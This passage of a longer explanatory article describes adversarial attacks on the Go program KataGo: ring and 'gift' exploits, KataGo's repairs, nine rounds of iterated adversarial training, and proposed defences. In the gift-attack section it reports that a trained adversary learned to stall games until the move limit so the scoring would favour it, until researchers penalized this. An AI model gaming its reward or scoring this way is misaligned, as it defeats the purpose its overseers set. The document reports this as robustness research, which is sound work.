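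Programs also missed unusual moves that some openings required. For one such opening, the flying dagger, KataGo's developers added a large collection of variations to its training. Opponents could also try mirror Go, copying each move on the opposite side of the board. Programs generally had no special defence against this, but they get many chances to play a good move that happens to break the symmetry, so mirror Go wins only occasionally.

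Wang and colleagues single out the ring attack because it works against the best programs even when they search deeply, consistently wins the game, and does not depend on an exact sequence of moves. Each earlier weakness lacked at least one of these features, and repairing it depended on people knowing what was wrong. Wu had seen programs misjudge rings in his own tests, but Wang and colleagues didn't know about the weakness until after their adversary had found it, and nobody had shown that an opponent could exploit it consistently.

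### Why self-play did not correct it

Self-play did little to train KataGo to judge rings better, because vulnerable rings appear in fewer than one game in a thousand. Wu says that even in professional Go, a notable case comes up only every few years and is usually news among commentators.

Training reduces the average penalty over all positions, and a rare mistake adds little to that average even if it is severe. Even if one position in a thousand contained a ring that KataGo wrongly considered safe with 99% confidence, each mistake would have a penalty of about 4.6, so correcting them all would reduce the average by at most 0.0046. Using the network's capacity to judge common positions slightly better may reduce the average more. Many rings are also alive, so a method that counts the same eyes twice often gives the right answer.

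Self-play can hide the mistake even when a vulnerable ring appears. Both players use the same network, so if it rates the ring as safe, the opponent is unlikely to play several moves attacking it. The ring may then survive to the end of the game, which will seem to confirm the network's estimate. The random noise in KataGo's training helps it try an unexpected move, but capturing a large ring usually takes a series of them.

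Tseng and colleagues similarly suggest that an opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning may discourage exploration and leave the network stuck with a faulty method of judging groups. They consider self-play a likely cause partly because a Go program they built without convolutional layers was also vulnerable to ring attacks. Wu's account of double counting might still be right for KataGo, but its convolutional layers can't be the only reason for the weakness.

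Wang and colleagues cite Brown (1951) and Heinrich and colleagues (2015) for the proof that idealized self-play converges on an unexploitable strategy. In Brown's version, called fictitious play, each player repeatedly chooses the best response to the mixture of everything the opponent has played so far. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the players' average strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium.

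KataGo's training differs from this in several ways. It doesn't calculate a best response, the most damaging possible opponent, at every step. It plays against its current network rather than a mixture of all its past strategies, and it learns from a moving window of recent games. In the 19-day run that Wu described, the window grew from 250,000 positions to about 22 million, out of some 241 million in total.

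In rock-paper-scissors, if each new player learns only to beat the latest one, play cycles endlessly from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. A player who responds to the entire history will instead gradually approach an even mixture of the three. Wang and colleagues cite Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) for the point that self-play may fail to converge in non-transitive games.

At least for games between KataGo and a weak player, the loop between KataGo, the adversary and human amateurs contradicts the expectation that self-play might go in circles among beginners but not at KataGo's level. That expectation follows from the argument by Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) that real games become more transitive as players improve.

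The adversary is weak against ordinary opponents, so the attack does not refute the narrower claim that games are mostly transitive when both players are strong. But even if that claim is true, KataGo is still vulnerable, because an attacker does not have to be good at Go in general to beat it. During self-play, KataGo plays only against networks of about its own strength, so it could keep improving in those games without ever meeting an opponent like the adversary.

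## KataGo's own repair by training on ring positions

Vulnerable rings had almost never appeared in KataGo's self-play games, so its creator, David Wu, began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. Within five months, KataGo's networks were easily beating the original cyclic adversary. Researchers then trained new attackers against three of the repaired networks, from May 2023, December 2023 and May 2024. All three networks lost many games, mostly to attacks that used rings of a different shape, and one also lost to an attack that used no ring.

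### Three tests of robustness

A program that has learned to beat one attacker may still lose to a new one, so its record against known attackers is weak evidence of safety. Tseng and colleagues proposed three ways to judge a repaired Go program.

They call a program human-robust if it doesn't lose through blunders that a person would avoid. To make this precise, they imagine an all-knowing observer who can ask a person of ordinary skill to choose some of the program's moves, without giving that person the benefit of hindsight. The program fails if the person would consistently and intentionally turn a loss into a win.

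The observer must choose the moments, because otherwise the person would need to guess when the program was about to blunder, or outplay it for the whole game. The word "intentionally" rules out accidental rescues. Beginners often capture stones that are already dead, which sometimes saves a group they didn't know was in danger, but they lose the habit as they improve. The test also needs a fixed set of opponents, here those someone could train with a reasonable amount of compute and gray-box access. Without that limit no program could pass, since one can imagine an unbeatable opponent that resigns whenever a human steps in.

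Training-compute robustness is about the cost of an attack. For a program with a fixed amount of compute per move,

R(p) = the least compute that can train an adversary to win at least a fraction 1 − p of its games,

where the adversary may use no more compute per move than the program does. Nobody can try every way of training an adversary, so a successful attack gives only an upper limit on R. One such limit always exists at the 50% level. Anyone who spent the program's own training compute again would get an equal opponent, which would win half the games. The useful figure is therefore the attacker's compute as a fraction of the program's. If the attacker could see the weights, the fraction would be zero, because a simple copy would do.

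Inference-compute robustness is the rate at which a program's results against an attacker improve as it searches more. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues had each program play a copy of itself whose search stayed fixed. If a program needs more extra search to beat an attacker than to beat its own copy, extra search is a poor defense against that attack.

### Starting games in the middle of an attack

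KataGo already had a way to train on situations that rarely come up in self-play. By late 2023, about 14% of its self-play games started from specially chosen positions instead of an empty board. The developers had used this method to teach it the flying dagger opening.

Wu spent several hours picking ring positions by hand from the original cyclic adversary's games. He included versions of the same group with different numbers of liberties, or with different numbers of eyes that look false but are real. About 0.08% of self-play games then started from these positions. In most of these positions, the attack was already under way. KataGo played both sides to the end as usual and learned from the result.

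Starting games from ring positions probably did more than make rings less rare in training. When the ring is almost surrounded at the start, the capture is much more likely to happen than in ordinary self-play, which gives the value head a clear example of its mistake.

Two months later, in a comment on the post *Go has been un-solved*, Wu reported that the network's predictions for many ring positions had changed dramatically. They were still improving with each new network, though some kinds of ring seemed harder to learn than others. Online players kept finding more arrangements that KataGo misjudged, and adding these to the training raised the share of ring games to a few tenths of a percent.

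With 200 visits per move, the last network from before the repair had lost all 50 test games against the original cyclic adversary. The May 2023 network, playing without any search, lost 118 of 2,000 games (5.9%) to the same adversary, according to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the project's website. When it searched with 1,600 visits, it won all 400 games. KataGo networks of several sizes improved at about the same rate relative to the amount of data they had seen, so the improvement probably came from the new positions rather than a change in network design.

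The repair against this one attacker took very little compute. Tseng and colleagues estimate that all of KataGo's training between December 2022 and May 2023 took about 2,800 GPU-days. If ring games took as much compute as other games, 0.08% of that total is about 2 GPU-days, and 0.3% is about 8. These figures exclude Wu's hours of manual work, and the network might not have learned from the ring games without the ordinary training around them.

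### Retraining the attacker in 2023

The 400 lost games show only that KataGo could beat an adversary that had stopped learning. Wang and colleagues then tried an adaptive attack, one trained against the repaired program. They trained the original cyclic adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, first against a network from partway through the repair and then against the May 2023 network. As before, they raised the victim's search in stages, this time up to 2,048 visits.

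The retrained adversary won 188 of 400 games (47%) against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 (17.5%) at 100,000 visits. With only 40 games, the true rate at the higher setting could be from about 7% to 33%. The adversary still won by capturing rings, but it made them in the middle of one side of the board, while the original adversary had made them in a corner.

The adversary's win rate against the 2022 network at 4,096 visits fell from 97.3% to 55.8%, so its new strategy seems to have partly replaced the old one.

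Attacking KataGo took more compute after the repair. The original adversary needed 1,206 GPU-days to go from random weights to a 94% win rate at 4,096 visits. The retrained one started with what the original had learned, and after another 1,155 GPU-days it was still winning less than half its games. Its win rate was rising when a conference deadline ended the run. From the slope of the curve, Wang and colleagues guessed that reaching 90% might take around 10,000 GPU-days.

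### A standard shape beats the December 2023 network

By December 2023, KataGo had trained on ring positions for a year. Since the repair began, it had trained on about 3.3 times as much data as the May network had. Tseng and colleagues attacked the strongest network available at the end of December. They continued training the May attacker for 1,098 GPU-days, switching to newer KataGo networks as they came out between August and December.

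The resulting adversary won 65% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 27% when it used 65,536. The adversary had trained against at most 1,024 visits, and mostly against 512 or fewer, so its method still sometimes worked against a search 64 times larger than the largest in training.

This attacker put nearly the same arrangement of stones inside the ring in every game, including a distinctive pattern that the researchers call a double cut. *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, describes a game at 65,536 visits. KataGo had loosely surrounded the adversary's central group by move 98, and the double cut was in place by move 122. KataGo had its last chance to save the ring at move 210. The adversary captured the ring at move 217 and won by 128.5 points.

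The December 2023 network was evidently open to more than one kind of ring. An adversary from Tseng and colleagues' separate experiment with repeated rounds of training had never trained against this network, yet it won 66% of games against it at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096. This is evidence against their suspicion that the repair had left KataGo misjudging fewer kinds of ring and so forced the attacker to use a narrower method.

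### The gift attack

To look for other weaknesses, the team took a version of the original adversary from before it relied on rings and trained it against the December 2023 network for about 1,700 GPU-days.

Partway through training, it began to drag games out with long ko fights until they reached the 900-move limit, when the training code scored the board as it stood. The researchers worried that it would learn to stall in positions it would lose if play continued. They first counted such games as losses, which reduced their share from 59% to 22%. They then penalized them more heavily than any ordinary loss, and the stalling stopped.

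The finished adversary won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, eight times as many as this network needs to be superhuman. It wins by getting KataGo to give away two stones at a point where the superko rule prevents KataGo from taking one back. Go players call the sequence "sending two, returning one".

A simplified example uses three neighbouring points in a row, A, B and C. The adversary's stones border A and B, and KataGo's stones border C.

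| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, KataGo to move | empty | KataGo | empty |
| KataGo plays A | KataGo | KataGo | empty |
| The adversary plays C, capturing two stones | empty | empty | adversary |
| KataGo would like to recapture by playing B | empty | KataGo | empty |

Positional superko forbids the recapture because it would restore the starting arrangement. The adversary can then fill B and keep A as an eye. If its group already has another eye, the gift brings the dead group to life.

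KataGo would gain nothing by playing A, even without the superko rule. It could connect at C or play elsewhere instead. It could also avoid repeating the board position, which superko forbids, by first making a threat elsewhere that the adversary has to answer. The attack works best when KataGo has no such threats.

Tseng and colleagues found the mistake strange because KataGo had trained under superko rules and its network's input marks moves that superko forbids. KataGo may make the mistake partly because the input marks only moves forbidden in the position the network is evaluating. When KataGo decides whether to play A, the recapture is still two moves away, so the input does not mark it as forbidden yet.

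The network receives the superko rule as an input, and its estimates for these positions should depend on that rule. Under situational superko the recapture at B would be legal, because the same arrangement would recur with the other player to move. But in the discussion under *Beyond the Board*, Wu reported that the network's raw output didn't change when he changed the rule. His best guess is that the network overgeneralized. Similar shapes appear fairly often in normal games, but the moves come in a different order and the shape is harmless.

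A single gift doesn't always decide the game. In one example from *Positional adversarial training*, KataGo estimated its winning chances at 98% by move 24. It first offered two stones at move 206, when this was harmless, and kept offering them. The gift at move 344 revived a dead group, but KataGo still seemed to be ahead. It then made the same mistake on the other side of the board at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

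The adversary searched 600 positions per move in these games, slightly more than KataGo, but it did not win by searching more. About half of those visits run its own much smaller network, so 600 of them take roughly as much computation as 300 of KataGo's. When Tseng and colleagues switched off search for this adversary and two others, each still won between 13% and 29% of its games against a victim using 512 visits.

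More search helps KataGo. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, and the adversary's win rate drops steeply once KataGo uses more than 1,024 visits. The adversary was also very specialized, winning no games against the 2022 network, even at 4 visits. But when Wu tested older networks on the positions it had produced, they misjudged them too. The older networks therefore probably have the same weakness, and the adversary just couldn't steer games against them into such positions.

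### Bigger rings against the May 2024 network

In February 2024, Wu added positions from the double-cut and gift attackers to KataGo's training. This worked faster than the first repair. By May 2024, the double-cut attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker lost all 200 of its games at 512 visits.

Tseng and colleagues then trained one more attacker, again starting from the one Wang and colleagues had trained in 2023. After only 293 more GPU-days of training, it won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Its win rate was still rising when they stopped the run to save compute.

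This attacker makes a larger, oblong ring. In one game at 65,536 visits, KataGo made its decisive mistake at move 198, when it closed the ring. The capture came at move 233, a much longer delay than in the attacks on the 2022 network. KataGo spent some of those moves trying to capture the stones around the ring, but a search at move 198 would still have had to look very far ahead to see the capture.

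The big-ring attacker also beat the December 2023 network more often than the double-cut attacker trained specifically against it, winning 35% of games at 65,536 visits compared with 27%. Tseng and colleagues therefore guess that the double-cut attacker had happened to find a narrow method that was hard to improve, and that the December network was not especially hard to attack.

The quick success also casts doubt on the earlier guess that a 90% win rate against the May 2023 network would take 10,000 GPU-days. The two attacks had different victims and training settings, so nobody can say how far off the guess was. But adversaries often improve in sudden jumps, as the original one did, so extrapolating from a period of slow progress can badly overestimate the compute an attack needs.

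### Human wins over a repaired network

Pelrine, the 6-dan amateur who had beaten several programs with rings, studied the new attackers' games and tried each of their three methods against the December 2023 network. He eventually won with all three, without computer help during play.

The gift attack worked only when KataGo played without search. At that setting, it was easy to get KataGo to give stones away, but harder to keep its lead small enough for the gifts to change the result. Several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo never offered the stones. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the position has to meet two conflicting conditions. If there are valuable moves elsewhere, KataGo plays those instead, but if there are none, its search spends more time on the gift and finds what comes next. Their adversary can balance these conditions by running KataGo's network during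 the game, which a person can't do.

Pelrine beat KataGo at 512 visits with the double-cut ring after more than 20 failed attempts. In the game he won, he hid the final threat behind another one. At move 277 he threatened to cut off some stones attached to the ring, an obviously valuable move that also filled some of the ring's liberties. KataGo let him capture them and would still have been well ahead if it had then saved the ring. Instead, it played elsewhere at move 280, and Pelrine's next move decided the outcome. KataGo also misplayed the critical move when the researchers gave it 4,096 visits.

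The big ring was much easier, and Pelrine beat KataGo at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. He gave the groups around the ring plenty of liberties, so that KataGo would have to detect the danger early. At move 232 KataGo could still have forced a seki between the ring and one of these groups, which would have given it time to capture another of them. It did not do so, and Pelrine captured the ring at move 253.

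One win with each method is not enough to estimate a win rate. But one method failed 20 times and the other only twice against the same network, which is further evidence that the repair blocked some kinds of ring much better than others.

### What the repair achieved

The table gives each attacker's total training compute, including that of any earlier attacker it started from.

| KataGo network | Attack | Victim visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's GPU-days | Share of KataGo's compute |
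|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | original ring | 4,096 | 97% | 2,223 | 10% |
| May 2023 | ring at the side | 4,096 | 47% | 3,378 | 13% |
| December 2023 | double-cut ring | 4,096 | 65% | 4,476 | 13% |
| December 2023 | double-cut ring | 65,536 | 27% | 4,476 | 13% |
| December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% | 1,865 | 6% |
| May 2024 | big ring | 4,096 | 75% | 3,671 | 9% |
| May 2024 | big ring | 65,536 | 56% | 3,671 | 9% |

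Wang and colleagues estimated that the original attack used 14% as much compute as KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues put the share at 10% because they estimated KataGo's training compute to be higher, allowing for the deeper searches in the volunteers' later games.

At 4,096 visits, the ring attackers' win rates rose from 47% to 75% between May 2023 and May 2024, although KataGo kept training on more ring positions. Seventeen months of this training did not make KataGo safe from rings. The rise doesn't mean that the repair was getting weaker, because the later attackers had different training settings and the researchers ended each run for practical reasons, not because it had reached its limit.

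None of the repaired networks achieves human robustness. An amateur could stop the ring attacks almost every time by capturing the adversary's group inside the ring, because that group has few liberties and cannot be defended. The gift attack is even easier to stop, because the player only has to keep the two stones.

The repair made it somewhat harder to train a successful attacker. No attacker has matched the original's 97% against a repaired network at 4,096 visits, and the ring attackers used more compute in total than the original did. But they all used a small fraction of the compute that went into training KataGo, and someone who already has a working adversary needs only the compute for the extra training. For the May 2024 network, that extra training took 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of KataGo's total.

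Extra search stops the gift attack fairly quickly, but KataGo has to add more search to beat the strongest ring attackers than to beat a copy of itself.

Defending against a known attack still takes far less compute than finding a new one. Training on a few GPU-days' worth of ring games made the original adversary almost harmless, while each new adversary took hundreds or thousands of GPU-days to train. But an attacker can train against the finished defense and needs only one method that works.

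In the discussion under *Beyond the Board*, Wu explained why training KataGo on some rings doesn't protect it from others. Rings can differ in size, in the number and type of eyes, in whether the group inside is alive, and in the liberties of each group. There may also be a ko, or a ring inside the ring. These features combine into an enormous number of situations, and each attacker finds one or two of them more or less by chance. Ordinary fights between large groups are just as varied, but self-play produces plenty of them. KataGo seems to transfer too little of what it learns from those fights to rings, so it needs separate examples, and a few tenths of a percent of its games can't cover every ring situation.

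The repair taught KataGo to judge many particular rings correctly, but evidently not to understand why a ring can be captured. A person who understands this doesn't need a new lesson for each shape.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have published an adaptive attack on any KataGo network newer than the one from May 2024, so it is unknown whether the current networks can withstand ring or gift attacks.

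KataGo's newer networks are certainly stronger at ordinary Go. According to its update log, KataGo's training site added the first of a series of larger, 28-block networks in May 2024. Tseng and colleagues did not attack this series because they would have had to rework their attack code to run it. In April 2026 the site added a 40-block network trained by a contributor with the company ZhiziGo, and by that summer it was the strongest on the site. The newest networks were trained on about 5.9 billion rows of data, compared with 4.3 billion for the May 2024 network.

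In the summer of 2026, KataGo also released a network based on transformers, the design behind large language models. The analysis service AI Sensei adopted it at once and promised customers "fewer misreads in complicated fights" in its announcement, *Transformers are here*. That is a seller's claim, and the announcement gives no results against adversaries. The new design may make KataGo better at evaluating rings, but the transformer program that Tseng and colleagues built for their experiments also lost to ring attacks.

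KataGo 1.16.4, from October 2025, has an experimental cache that helps people study games by carrying what the program finds about a blind spot back to earlier positions. Someone reviewing a lost game can play through to the capture of a ring, step back, and get a better evaluation of the moves that led to it. The cache doesn't repair the network, and an opponent in a real game has no reason to reveal the capture in advance.

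The ratings on KataGo's site can't settle the question either, because they come from about two million games between KataGo networks. The site mixes different networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but a weakness that all of them share would hardly show up in the ratings, since none of them plays to exploit it.

Recent games against people are no better as a test. Shin Jin-seo apparently won his match with orthodox play, and Ke Jie advised playing dumb but didn't support that advice with games against a particular network.

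Ring positions do not appear in the update log, but they did not appear there in December 2022 either, when the repair began, so the log is little help in judging whether KataGo still trains on them. If the ring games have stayed in the training data, the old attackers should still lose to the new networks. A newly trained attacker would probably win a substantial share of its games, as one did against each of the three repaired networks that researchers tested. The compute needed to train it is harder to predict, since the extra compute for those attacks ranged from 293 to about 1,700 GPU-days and did not rise steadily as KataGo improved.

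## Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's official training covered hand-picked rings, and each repaired network then lost to a newly trained adversary. Tseng and colleagues tested whether a program would run out of weaknesses if attack and repair kept alternating. They began with the 2022 network, which had no special training on rings, and ran nine rounds of what they call iterated adversarial training. The final network beat all the adversaries it had trained against, but each of three new adversaries won most of its games against it at some search settings.

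### The procedure

Call the 2022 network victim 0 and the original cyclic adversary adversary 0. Round n then has two stages:

1. Train victim n, starting from victim n − 1. It plays 18% of its games against a frozen copy of adversary n − 1 and the other 82% against itself.
2. Train adversary n, starting from adversary n − 1, by victim-play against a frozen copy of victim n.

The self-play games keep the victim from forgetting ordinary Go. In trial runs, the researchers varied the self-play share of the training data from 25% to 99%. At 80% or less, the network often became much weaker at normal play, and at 95% or more it was slower to learn how to beat the adversary. They settled on 90%. A self-play game yields about twice as much data for the policy head, because the network learns from both sides' moves, so 82% of the games supply 90% of the data:

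(82 × 2) ÷ (82 × 2 + 18) ≈ 0.90

KataGo's official training used a far smaller share of ring games, and someone had to recognize the dangerous positions. In the new procedure, the victim plays whole games against the adversary. The victim learns less from each game, but the procedure requires no knowledge of Go, so it can be repeated with each new attack.

The researchers stopped training a victim when its win rate against the adversary levelled off. They picked a version by hand, favouring one where versions from nearby points in the training run also did well. They stopped training an adversary when it was winning most of its games against a victim with a certain amount of search, or when it had used up its compute budget. These limits varied from round to round. The last column of the table gives the most search that each adversary faced in training.

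| Round | Victim's GPU-days | Adversary's GPU-days | Victim's maximum visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 | |

### Results between all the versions

Tseng and colleagues then played every adversary against every victim. With at least 16 visits, a victim usually beat the adversary it had just trained against and all the earlier ones. At 256 visits, each victim quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against its latest training opponent. Most adversaries could beat the victim they had trained against, at least when it used little search, and generally beat the older victims too.

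The two sides therefore weren't repeating a cycle in which new versions lost the abilities of older ones. This was partly luck for the victims, whose training data included games from all the previous rounds, though the researchers hadn't planned this. The adversaries' data from one round dropped out during the next, but their newer attacks still worked on older victims.

Adversaries 5, 6 and 8 did badly against their own victims at 16 visits or more. Adversary 9 later beat all of those victims, even at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues think the three earlier adversaries more likely got stuck refining a mediocre attack than faced victims that were hard to beat. Two of the three also had fairly short training runs.

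The victims rarely achieved a perfect record, even against a known opponent that plays terrible Go. In the first round, the victim's win rate levelled off after 14 GPU-days, and the researchers continued training to 61 GPU-days in the hope of reaching 100%. In the ninth, it stayed around 97% for the whole run. All the victims remained vulnerable when they used very little search.

Victim 9 also became slightly weaker at ordinary Go. The 2022 network won 66% of its games against victim 9 when both used 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues estimate victim 9's Elo rating at 5,017, about 107 points below the 2022 network's but still far above any human's.

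### Testing the last victim

No victim trained against adversary 9, so its games against victim 9 test whether any successful attacks remained after nine rounds. Adversary 9 won 59% of games when the victim used 4,096 visits and 42% when it used 65,536, although the adversary had trained only against victims using 512 visits or fewer.

Adversary 9 and its predecessors took 7,337 GPU-days to train, or 26% of the 28,296 attributed to victim 9. The victim's figure includes KataGo's original training and the training of the adversaries that the victim trained against, so most of the attackers' compute is counted in both figures. The last stage of the attack took only 1,005 GPU-days, but it started from adversary 8, which an outsider would not have.

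A more realistic attacker would have the public 2022 network and the finished victim 9, but none of the versions in between. To imitate this, the researchers took an early version of the original adversary that did not yet rely on rings and trained it against victim 9 alone. After about 500 GPU-days, it was winning over 60% of games at 256 visits. By 1,401 GPU-days, less than 5% of the victim's compute, it was winning 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and its progress had stalled.

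This attacker gets the victim to build a ring containing bamboo joints, a common shape in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap. If the opponent plays on one of the two points in the gap, the player can still connect the pairs by playing on the other. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, describes a game in which the ring had formed by move 102 and the adversary then spent more than 100 moves surrounding it. At move 217 the adversary threatened to split the joints. The victim connected them at moves 218 and 220, each time filling one of its own liberties. The victim made its fatal mistake at move 222 and lost the whole ring on the next move. The adversary had left many of its own stones in atari, and the victim could have saved the ring by capturing some of them.

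A third attacker started from the finished original adversary and trained for another 211 GPU-days. It won 91% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. It begins by passing several times, and in one annotated game it placed its first stone at move 9. When it plays Black, the passing works only because a default KataGo setting prevents the victim from passing in reply and winning on komi. Turning the setting off stops the attack as Black, but Tseng and colleagues expect that an adversary trained with the setting off would have found another way to capture a ring.

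Both kinds of test were needed, because adversary 9's wins alone might have meant that only someone with the full chain of earlier versions could beat victim 9. If victim 9 had been tested only against the two separately trained attackers, it would have looked nearly safe at 4,096 visits, even though adversary 9 won most of its games at that setting.

Failed attacks are weak evidence of safety, because nobody can predict how an adversary's training will go. With more training, the bamboo-joint attacker might have improved suddenly, as the original adversary did. The network an adversary starts from also seems to matter. When the researchers trained an adversary starting from a copy of the 2022 network, its win rate against that network stayed flat for 50 million training steps.

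*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) gives a related reason to train new attackers for each defence. It tested six defences for reinforcement-learning agents, each against 432 versions of one attack method that differed in their training settings. The settings that produced the strongest 5% of attackers against one defence overlapped little with those that worked best against another. A defence can therefore look strong just because the tester reused settings that had worked against other defences.

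### Rings the victim had not seen

All the adversaries in the nine rounds won by capturing rings, but the rings differed. Adversary 1 kept a small living group inside the ring and got the victim to make a ring with an eye. Adversary 2 built a very large inner group. Adversaries 4 to 6 used a small one and set it up in a new way, by claiming some territory with the future inner group at its edge, then letting the victim come in and cut that group off. Adversaries 7 and 8 added ko fights to the inner group. The rings also moved from the corner towards the centre in rounds 3 and 4, and changed size several times.

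Adversary 9 at first used two ko fights, then switched to a diamond of four stones, which the victim surrounds with a square ring. In one game at 65,536 visits, the diamond was complete at move 39 and the ring by move 80. The ring was already lost by the time the adversary closed its outer wall at move 193, but the adversary did not capture it until move 231.

Tseng and colleagues think that a person who knows how to beat one of these attacks would almost certainly know how to beat them all, despite their differences. The victim, however, needed new examples to learn about new kinds of ring.

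The victims' training generalized a little to an unfamiliar ring attack. The victims also played the double-cut attacker, which had trained against KataGo's official networks and which none of them had met. They got better at beating it up to round 4, then stopped improving against it. It won only 5% of its games against victim 9. The plateau may be because some of the later adversaries were weak. Those adversaries also all descended from the same attacker, so they may have been too similar to teach the victims anything more general.

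### Eighteen times the compute

Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the victims. A victim starts out strong and has to learn to beat one fixed opponent that repeats the same trick. An adversary has to discover a trick that works, and its training games take more compute as the victim searches more deeply.

Some of the difference in compute was avoidable. In round 4, the researchers made the task too hard too soon, and the adversary's win rate dropped to 3%. They suspect that starting with an easier task would have saved 420 GPU-days. Even without those GPU-days, the adversaries would have taken more than 16 times as much compute as the victims.

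This limited the number and quality of the rounds. From round 6, the researchers planned to stop most adversaries after roughly 250 million training steps, without expecting them to beat a victim that searched deeply. They weren't sure a victim learns much from such weak opponents.

Tseng and colleagues suggest that a Go program might become fully robust if it trained against enough different attacks, since repairing any known one takes so little compute. If an attack took no more compute than a repair, the same total compute would have allowed about 85 rounds instead of nine. But the defender did not improve against the double-cut attacker after round 4, which suggests that more rounds of the same kind might not be enough and that the attacks would probably also need to be more varied.

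### Finding weaknesses without training an opponent

Latent adversarial training, one of the methods they propose, looks for weaknesses in the network's activations instead of in games. The defender adds a small change δ to the activations h, chosen to cause the largest error, and trains the network to give the right answer anyway:

minimize over the weights: the average of max loss(h + δ), with the size of δ at most ε

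Finding a harmful change δ can take just a few passes through the network. The method needs access to the weights, which a defender has. In Go, the hard part may be knowing the right output after the change. If δ makes the activations resemble those of a lost position, training the network to ignore δ would train it to give wrong outputs. Nobody appears to have published a test of the method on a strong Go program.

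*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes another way to save compute. Its method, MADRID, searches for a varied set of situations in which an agent plays badly, without training an adversary or using the agent's weights. An opponent might not be able to steer a real Go game into such a position, but that matters less for a defender, because KataGo can start training games from any position, as it does with the rings that Wu picked by hand. MADRID could in principle pick positions automatically, but it would still need a way to tell that KataGo had misjudged one.

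### Populations and regularized self-play

Other proposals would change self-play itself. Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, keeps a population of policies. It plays them against one another, finds the mixture that none of them can exploit, trains a new policy to beat that mixture as thoroughly as possible, and adds the new policy to the population. In theory, repeating this long enough reduces the mixture's exploitability to zero. Each new policy is much like an adversary trained by victim-play, so PSRO has a real chance of finding rings.

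It also has the same bottleneck, because every policy added to the population requires a full run of reinforcement learning. *Pipeline PSRO* (2020) introduced a version that trains several policies in parallel, and used Barrage Stratego, a smaller form of the board game Stratego, as a large test case. Parallel training can shorten the wait, but each policy still needs its own run.

DeepNash, a DeepMind program for Stratego, uses regularization instead, which means that training penalizes a policy for moving too far from a reference policy. Stratego players hide their pieces' identities from each other, and its game tree is far larger than Go's. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), DeepNash ranked third among players on the Gravon platform. A related method, magnetic mirror descent, chooses the new policy π that maximizes

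average value of π's actions − α × KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) × KL(π, current policy)

KL measures how much two policies differ, and ρ is the reference policy, which can be random play. The first penalty keeps the policy from committing entirely to one strategy, and the second keeps each change small. In rock-paper-scissors, the two penalties together damp the endless jumps from rock to paper to scissors.

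In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) tested PSRO, DeepNash's method and five others on five games with hidden information, including Liar's Dice and versions of tic-tac-toe in which players can't see each other's moves. These games are small enough to calculate the best possible opponent exactly, usually in under two minutes, so the researchers could measure exploitability itself rather than a lower bound. Across 7,000 training runs, PSRO mostly did poorly. DeepNash's method usually did worse than ordinary policy-gradient methods, which make successful actions more likely while limiting each update, though it sometimes matched them. Magnetic mirror descent was among the best, roughly level with the other policy-gradient methods.

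The result is a reason not to rely on theoretical guarantees when predicting how well a method will perform. But Rudolph and colleagues tested only the original PSRO, trained every method for just 10 million steps, and used four fairly similar games. They don't claim that the ranking would hold everywhere.

A program trained with regularized self-play has since beaten the best humans at Stratego. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues introduced the program, Ataraxos, in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025). It won 15 games, drew four and lost one against Pim Niemeijer, whom they describe as the most decorated Stratego player ever. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and earned extra money for each win or draw. The researchers also found that relaxing the regularization too quickly during training often made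 the program easy to exploit.

That was a harder test than an ordinary match, but 20 games against one person are far fewer than the million or so that the original cyclic adversary played.

A program can beat people in such games without population methods. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained by plain self-play, on four GPUs for seven days, to play a strategy game with hidden information. The program beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. Those matches measure its strength against good players, but give little evidence of how it would fare against an opponent trained specifically to beat it.

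It is also unclear how well these methods would carry over to Go. Regularization helps in hidden-information games partly because a good player has to be unpredictable. In Go, both players see the whole board, so unpredictability matters less. Somewhat more varied play might also still produce too few captured rings to learn from. No one appears to have published a test of PSRO or DeepNash's method on a superhuman Go program.

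### A victim that keeps learning

Every attack on KataGo so far has relied on a frozen victim. Tseng and colleagues suggest letting the program update while it is under attack. The compute requirements seem to favour the defender, since a victim in the nine rounds needed at most 85 GPU-days to learn to beat a new adversary, while most adversaries needed hundreds. If an attacker has to play thousands of games to find a weakness, the program might fix it before the attack becomes reliable.

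This could work for a program that runs only on its owner's servers. It would not protect KataGo, because an attacker could still train against a frozen copy. Even on a private server, the program would have to lose some games before it could learn from them. Pelrine won with a method worked out on another program, which suggests that the first loss could come without warning.

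## Replacing the network with a vision transformer

The first two defences changed the games that KataGo learned from but kept its convolutional network. For their third defence, Tseng and colleagues kept KataGo's training method and replaced the network with a vision transformer, a design first developed for recognizing images. The resulting program also lost to ring attacks.

### Convolution and attention

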